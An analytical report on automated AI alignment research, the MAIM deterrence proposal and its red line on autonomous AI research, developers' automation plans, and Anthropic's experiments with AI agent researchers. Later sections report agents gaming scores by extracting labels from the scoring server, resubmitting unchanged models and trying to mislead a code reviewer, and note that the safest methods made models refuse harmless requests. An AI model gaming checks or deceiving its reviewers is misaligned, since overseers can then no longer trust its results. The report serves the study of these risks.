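# Automated alignment research and the proposed red line on AI recursion

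## The proposed red line and the threat behind it

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to research how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The leading AI developers plan to hand much of that research to AI agents. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a 2025 proposal in which rival states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Under MAIM, fully autonomous AI research is grounds for sabotage and therefore a red line, meaning an activity that a state says or implies would bring a forceful response.

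The developers' plans call for autonomous AI research, which the red line forbids. As first stated, the red line applies regardless of the research's purpose.

Alignment research, such as training a model to be honest and to defer to humans, is one part of safety research, which also includes evaluation, monitoring, security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes its whole first chapter to risk assessment, before discussing how to build a trustworthy system. Testing whether a model can escape the closed environment its developer runs it in would be safety research of that kind. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or the same at lower cost. An example is a training method that reaches a given level of performance with half the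 computing power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, McKay's trade-press report on the paper, identifies Schmidt as the former chief executive of Google and Wang as the then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, which builds frontier models. The three wrote as private authors, and the paper commits no state to anything.

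They argue that if a state sees a rival racing towards superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), it has reason to disable the project before completion, whatever the rival promises about peaceful use. If the rival loses control of the system, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, perhaps with a weapon that cancels their nuclear deterrents. A state that expects its own project to be disabled has less reason to start one. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation after an attack.

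Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an example of an escalation ladder for the sabotage, from the least to the most severe:

| Rung | Actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the files that make up a trained model); quietly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on datacentres or the power plants that feed them; deleting code |
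| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on datacentres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many datacentres; threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI |

They expect deterrence to rest mainly on the lower rungs and call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". Training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. They estimate that an underground datacentre, built to escape the upper rungs, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), one of several critiques, challenges the assumption that rivals can see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work.

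The authors deny that they advocate attacks. They say MAIM describes a situation that states are already in or close to, and that it needs no treaty, only recognition by states. But the paper also recommends that states enlarge their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects. The evidence for MAIM as a description is mostly nuclear history: the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, and the American debate of the early 1960s about crippling China's weapons programme. The claim that states would treat an AI company the same way is an argument by analogy.

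No government appears to have adopted MAIM or declared autonomous AI research a red line. The two leading AI powers, the US and China, have so far only held talks, and what has been reported of them does not cover autonomous research. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue, due to meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, according to the American side, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. At their November meeting in China, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, though VOA's *US, China leaders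 agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

The closest thing to a Chinese statement on the subject appeared the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

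Two papers also support this conclusion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, urged countries to consider clarifying whether and how they would deter another actor from scaling up automated AI research. This advice suggests that no country had yet done so. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja conceded to critics that few people yet view building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

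This bears on the claim that MAIM is already in force. MAIM's proponents say deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge, and on the public record it is not. A state could still hold the policy in private, and a government adviser should probably plan for that, but an unannounced threat does little to deter and leaves a developer to guess what would trigger it.

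### Intelligence recursion

The red line would prohibit what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, or simply a recursion: "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". They have in mind a population of AIs that together design the next generation, rather than the single self-rewriting program suggested by the older phrase "recursive self-improvement". In their example, an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times, providing the labour of a million researchers. They say that even a tenfold speed-up in progress would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and they do not assume a millionfold one.

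They single out the recursion because they think it is the likeliest route both to a strategic monopoly and to a loss of control. Their case on control is the more detailed. Safeguards for today's systems are only partly reliable, and a recursion would depend on them from its first step. Nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages without risking the disaster the tests are meant to prevent. They call losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start a "full-throttle" recursion with the best existing safeguards. They also fear that competition would make officials accept the gamble. Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton put the highest tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They think governments in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk.

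The March 2025 paper uses the phrase "red line" only for the public release of models with the skills of an expert virologist, not for recursion, and it directs the threat of sabotage at "destabilizing" projects in general. Hendrycks and Khoja made the red line on recursion explicit that September, in reply to the complaint that MAIM had no red lines. They wrote that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI fully autonomously.

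They also defended leaving the edge of the line vague. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Vagueness may well help deter attacks, which are deliberate, but it works less well for research, where a developer can drift from AI-assisted to autonomous work one task at a time. AI companies also set their own thresholds, in different places.

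### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues explain how autonomous research could speed up even though research in most fields gets harder as it goes on. They consider only software, because developers can use better software almost at once, while new chips and datacentres take years.

The loop starts when AI systems can do AI research at expert level and join the workforce in very large numbers. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the units of text that language models produce) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens for a day of research work, so this capacity is equivalent to about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's. These AI researchers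 then find better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to run models. The same chips can then support more AI researchers, or more able ones, which find the next round of improvements.

Against this works the fact that good ideas run out. Economists who study innovation often write the balance as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is the effective amount of research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. It gives the number of times that software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour.

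- If r is below 1, diminishing returns win. The AI workforce still grows, but not fast enough to make up for the ideas getting harder, and progress fades.
- If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. It cannot stay there for ever, because of physical limits on computation.

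Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 fitted the model to historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those numbers, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes roughly 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings, and nine take 17 months, so AI progress would run ten times as fast as now about a year and a half after full automation.

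This calculation uses a simple model with shaky inputs. Two of the three 90% intervals for r reach well below 1, one of them down to 0.38, so the same data are compatible with progress that fades. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from the chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

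Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow or stop the loop. The first, diminishing returns, is the only one that r covers. The second is a shortage of computing power and data. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that a software-only explosion cannot happen. Internet data is running short, although AI research is well suited to the alternative, where models learn from attempts that a computer can check. The third is that some tasks may be hard to automate and delay all the others, though there is hardly any evidence on this. The fourth is time, because a frontier training run can take three months or more and a larger workforce does not obviously shorten it.

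They conclude that automation has not yet brought the productivity gains an explosion would need, and that newer systems are probably getting close.

For a rival state, when AI progress speeds up matters as much as how fast it eventually gets. On the central numbers, the first three doublings take ten and a half months, after which progress is a little more than twice as fast as today. Most of the acceleration comes in the half-year or so after that. Hendrycks and Khoja put the length of a recursion at months to years, and these numbers support them against the objection that it might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. But a rival that waits for proof of acceleration will have used up most of its time to respond. It is therefore tempted to act on earlier signs, such as a datacentre full of AI agents running AI experiments, and automated safety research produces the same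 signs.

### What the paper says about safety research

Much depends on whether Hendrycks and colleagues allowed for safety research, so the passages where they might have done so are worth examining.

Where they define recursion, they describe control as a continual process, more like steering a large institution than solving a puzzle, and reject the idea that researchers could solve it beforehand. They do not say whether autonomous work on control would count as recursion. The definition appears to include such work, since research on making AI safe is AI research.

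Their account of sabotage does not mention safety research. They write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. A developer's good intentions therefore help only if the rival believes in them.

The passage on telling destabilising projects from "acceptable use" is the most promising, but its example of acceptable use is a datacentre that only runs AI services for consumers. The authors want inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only a verdict, to determine whether a facility is creating new destabilising models. A laboratory where AI agents train experimental models to study alignment is neither a consumer service nor clearly a destabilising project, and the passage doesn't explain how to classify it.

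The paper covers this most fully in its discussion of loss of control. It calls a recursion project "currently ill-advised" and then lists safeguards for anyone who runs one regardless: limiting the AIs' hacking abilities, cutting the datacentre off from outside networks, probing the AIs for signs of deception, and having humans review the work, which slows everything to human speed. Because the AI researchers would change quickly, the safeguards would have to change with them, and the paper says that "AIs themselves will need to research how to improve these safeguards." An appendix proposes the share of computing power spent on upgrading safeguards as a measure of how well a recursion is going.

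The paper makes no exemption for safety research. It mentions automated safety research only as something a recursion would need once under way, and it advises against starting one. It would allow a later recursion that is slow and under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits, in a period of economic growth and détente. It sets no date for this and does not say who should work out the safeguards in the meantime.

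## What developers plan to automate, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI systems to do a growing share of safety research. OpenAI has set a date for an AI that can do this research, Anthropic already runs projects in which AI does it, and Google DeepMind has said that automating it may become necessary. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the same AI also does capabilities research, so a rival could not tell from the system alone which kind of research it was doing.

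### OpenAI

OpenAI announced the first of these plans in July 2023. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on large amounts of computing power to align systems smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike publicly complained that safety had taken second place to products. The South China Morning Post reported that the company then faced controversy over its approach to safety (*OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Leike went to Anthropic to work on the same problem.

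OpenAI's 2023 team set out to build a specialist in alignment, but the company now wants a general automated AI researcher that "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the system would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first gave two target dates for the plan in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The first was September 2026, for an automated "research intern" that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met this goal. The second date is March 2028, for the automated AI researcher.

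People still direct the intern closely. They set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. They still do a large volume of work. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total, but by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

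OpenAI has published much less about the 2028 system. It promises human supervision without saying what the supervisors would do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). That sounds much like the population of AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of recursion.

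OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full "recursive self-improvement", the industry's usual name for recursion, and that a rapid version is not necessarily something to pursue. But it calls progress towards an aligned version important for its mission. This is probably best read as a plan to approach the red line without having decided whether to cross it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company has handed AI development to its Claude models in stages. At first, staff copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", Claude would build and train its own successors. Anthropic gives no date for this and says it is not inevitable.

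By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

Anthropic tested one part of this judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions when its researchers had taken a detour. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, and 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that Claude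 is getting better at spotting some human mistakes, which is far short of directing research.

In September, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision.

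Anthropic uses the same models for alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its researchers gave nine copies of Claude an open alignment problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. Humans chose the problem and how to score answers. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude search the literature, propose training methods and test them against ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy. An AI agent also did part of the supervision, reading every proposed method before it was run.

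Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans. It also thinks AI could soon handle alignment post-training, the stage after a model's main training run in which developers shape its behaviour. This stage is part of building a model, so an AI that did it for its successor would be doing part of what the red line describes.

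### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has been less specific. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company warn that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could leave people very little time to notice and fix problems, and that AI systems may therefore have to take on more of the safety work. They think their approach could be applied to AI that does safety research, though they did not design it mainly for that.

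The company appears to have set no public date for any of this. On capabilities, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September 2026 that it was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals.

| Plan | What AI takes over | What humans keep | Capabilities research too? |
|---|---|---|---|
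| OpenAI, Superalignment (2023, ended 2024) | Alignment research at roughly human level | Building and testing the first system | Not part of the plan |
| OpenAI, research intern (September 2026) | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days | Priorities, judging results, decisions to scale, pause or deploy | Yes |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher (March 2028) | Research on deep learning and alignment | "Supervision", with no further detail | Yes |
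| Anthropic, Claude in 2026 | Most coding; experiments with a set goal; some alignment projects from idea to result | Choice of problem, scoring, inspection of methods and results | Yes |
| Anthropic, "closing the loop" (no date) | Building and training successors, perhaps aligning them | Oversight and verification | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (no date) | A growing share of safety tasks | Not specified | Not specified |

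### From assistance to autonomous research

Fortune notes that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any contribution by AI to improving AI models, while others mean only fully autonomous work. The red line covers only fully autonomous work. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, because developers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

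OpenAI sorts its agents' work with a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six activities: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and data, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. When AI assists, a person chooses what to work on and designs the study, and the AI does much of the building and running. OpenAI's research intern mostly works this way.

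AI does the research when it designs the experiments and interprets the results, and a person supplies only the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic's alignment projects have reached this point on a few chosen problems. In a recursion, which no developer claims to have reached, AI would also decide what to work on, and its results would go into the next model with little human involvement.

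Code review shows how a developer can drift into automating more of its work. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code than people could read, and Claude now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Each step like this is a reasonable response to a backlog, but it also removes some human involvement.

Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. People would spend their time setting direction, which is a small fraction of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. If that is right, a project could stay within the red line by keeping humans in charge of its direction, and still produce much of the acceleration that a rival fears.

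### The developers' reasons

Developers' most common reason for automating alignment research is that safety research has to keep pace with capabilities research. Anthropic says that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep up, and that automated research could help it solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI agents.

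Developers plan to automate alignment research because they are short of people to do it. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). That is a large transfer for one company, but Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that a developer could run millions of AI researchers once AI reaches expert level. If most of those worked on capabilities, no plausible amount of hiring would let human safety researchers keep up.

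Another problem is supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Anthropic had its nine copies of Claude work on a small version of this problem, in which a weak model, standing in for humans, has to train a stronger one.

Some alignment problems are also easy to delegate to AI agents. The weak-to-strong problem has a single score, so an agent can try an idea, check the score and try again, and people can delegate a very large number of such problems. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, or a sense of which ideas are likely to work. The hard part of alignment research would then be checking results rather than thinking of ideas.

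Anthropic chose this problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and it says that most alignment problems are much less tidy. It also says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems, whose answers are hard to score. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will let it train automated researchers to judge the fuzzier work too. Until then, the argument for automating well-specified problems supports automating capabilities research at least as much as safety research. Anthropic also insists that humans must keep inspecting both the methods and the results, since its agents tried to game the scoring even in this simple setting.

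These are the reasons of companies that would gain commercially from the same systems, and whether they justify an exemption is a separate matter.

### Calls for a slower pace

Employees of the firms with these plans have also asked for ways to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

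People in charge of the automation back the letter. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, Pachocki signed it, as did Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a co-author of *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories do not mention automated safety research. They want time to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they do not say whether AI systems should do that work, or whether a slowdown in "automated AI development" would apply if they did.

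Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He argued that developers should pursue this use of AI "very carefully, if at all". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

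Amodei meant slower progress in capabilities, not a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In summarising his three steps, he did not distinguish between safety research done by people and by AI.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

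On 30 November, Amodei addressed automated safety research directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Regulators could extend the wait, which he compared to a control rod in a reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). NTV reports that he would allow only narrow exceptions, for safety and alignment testing.

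Anthropic has begun applying a 14-day version of the wait to its own models, with an exemption for safety work. If NTV's wording is exact, this exemption is broader than the one Amodei proposes for the law, which covers testing. An AI that trains a model to be more honest, for example, is doing safety work but not testing.

Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with them by then. Some critics want much more. Congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

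In August, OpenAI limited research on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure facilities. In the workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI concludes that computing power under new controls will naturally shift to other uses. If a waiting period exempted safety work, developers would therefore probably shift computing power to safety work and to anything they could present as safety work.

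Amodei's waiting period and the red line restrict different research. The waiting period would delay even closely supervised capabilities research, but Anthropic's version would let an AI start autonomous alignment research the day its training ends. The red line as first stated allows the supervised capabilities research and forbids the autonomous alignment research. A developer could therefore comply fully with the waiting period and still give a rival grounds for sabotage by crossing the red line.

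## What automated safety researchers have done so far

The fullest public accounts of AI agents doing alignment research from idea to result come from two Anthropic experiments, in April and August 2026. In both, the agents worked on problems that a computer could score, and they did well. When independent researchers gave agents open-ended questions with no automatic score, the agents could still do the engineering, but experts rejected the resulting research.

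### The weak-to-strong experiment

The April experiment was on the weak-to-strong problem, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small language models that anyone can download, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The teacher labelled the better answer in each pair of chatbot answers, often wrongly, and the student trained on those labels. The research problem was to find a training method that would make the student as good as if all the labels had been correct.

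The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better answer 60% of the time and a correctly trained student picks it 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 65% recovers 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25. One that gets it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

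To set the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had the code for the human baselines and tools for training and running models. The copies posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. To test an idea, a copy sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

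Anthropic also gave each copy its own, deliberately vague, starting direction. One copy's prompt suggested interpretability tools, for example, and another's suggested giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. The copies did much worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. When they were free to choose their own, they tested ideas in small experiments before committing to a full training run.

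After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Most of the methods were simple enough for the researchers to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data. This tended to remove examples whose labels disagreed with those of similar examples. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking such ideas than they would have spent thinking of them.

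The comparison between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The two people tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones. The agents could also query the scoring server as often as they liked, so they partly selected methods that happened to do well on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes the tests on fresh data more informative than the headline score.

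### Gaming the score, and the failure in production

The agents gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On a maths task, where the student had to judge whether an answer was right, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and went with the most common answer.
- On a coding task, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. They also worked out which language model had written each piece of code, and which models were usually right.
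- Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would change its answer to one question, leave the rest alone and see whether the score rose.
- Some trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. When the team patched one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The team used chat answers for the main experiment because that task was harder to game than maths or code.

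The best method generalised to the maths task with a PGR of 0.94 and to the coding task with 0.47, about twice the human baseline. The second method the team tried reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. The best method's success was therefore not limited to one dataset, but how well a method generalises depends on which of the student's abilities it relies on.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using its own training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Published accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' "most effective" one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed. But in the technical report, Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78. If they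 are right, nobody has published a production test of the winning method, which scored 0.97, and the failure is weaker evidence than the press coverage suggests. The Sonnet 4 trial is still the only production test of anything the agents found in April. Wen and colleagues think their way of reading Sonnet 4's preferences may have been too crude. They also accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

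### Ten alignment failures

Wen and colleagues recommended that future agents work against several datasets at once and face a final test on data they had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did both in August, with agents running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each, they picked an open model of two to seven billion parameters that showed the problem. The agents then worked through a loop:

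1. Four agents search the research literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five other agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
3. A further copy of Claude reads the agent's code. It blocks any method that uses test data or copies the answers of a stronger model. Another check compares the code with the paper.
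4. The agent trains the target model for about half an hour on one GPU (the type of chip used to train AI).
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the score, and the agent begins again.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

The score resembles PGR. For each benchmark, training closes some share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero.

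Chen and colleagues also held back one benchmark for each failure, stored where the agents could not read it. Agents working on hallucination, for instance, never saw a test of whether summaries match their sources. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when the team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns of conversation. These results are much better evidence of real improvement than April's, although the larger models were still small by frontier standards.

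The improvements were often partial. On sycophancy, the best method closed about 26% of the distance to a perfect score. The improvements also depended on scoring agents on several benchmarks. When the team scored agents working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes) on a single benchmark, the winner closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and on a third the distance grew by 12%.

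### The check on general capability

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and training that reduces one fault can damage other skills. The team therefore tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

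The study's check for lost ability was loose, because each test had only 200 or 300 questions and could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, that instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check rules out a collapse in ability, but the methods may well have achieved some of the gain in safety by making the models less useful.

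Two longer runs show the same trade-off. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Both models improved on all ten. But the methods with the highest safety scores also made the models refuse more harmless requests, so they failed a check the team had added for this. On the smaller model, the best method that passed the check scored about 22, while the best rejected method scored 48.

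### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, excluding GPUs, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

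The team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents saw a score after every attempt, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but failing to improve a single benchmark is enough to keep a score from rising above zero. Researchers at a leading developer, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

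The comparison supports a division of labour in which people choose the problems and build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The search seems to need little human guidance. In 30 further runs, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The agents were not very inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' advantage came mostly from quickly trying variants of known methods and keeping the ones that worked. Much practical research is done this way, but success at it is not evidence that agents can find a new approach when the known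 ones fail.

### Cheating and the test on a frontier model

After each run, the team had Claude look for cheating in the full record of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. Claude flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. Some cases fell into more than one group. Of the flagged methods, only resubmissions reached the top three, and none became a reported result.

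This compares well with April, but the 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that Claude noticed in other copies of Claude. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to raise its score could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

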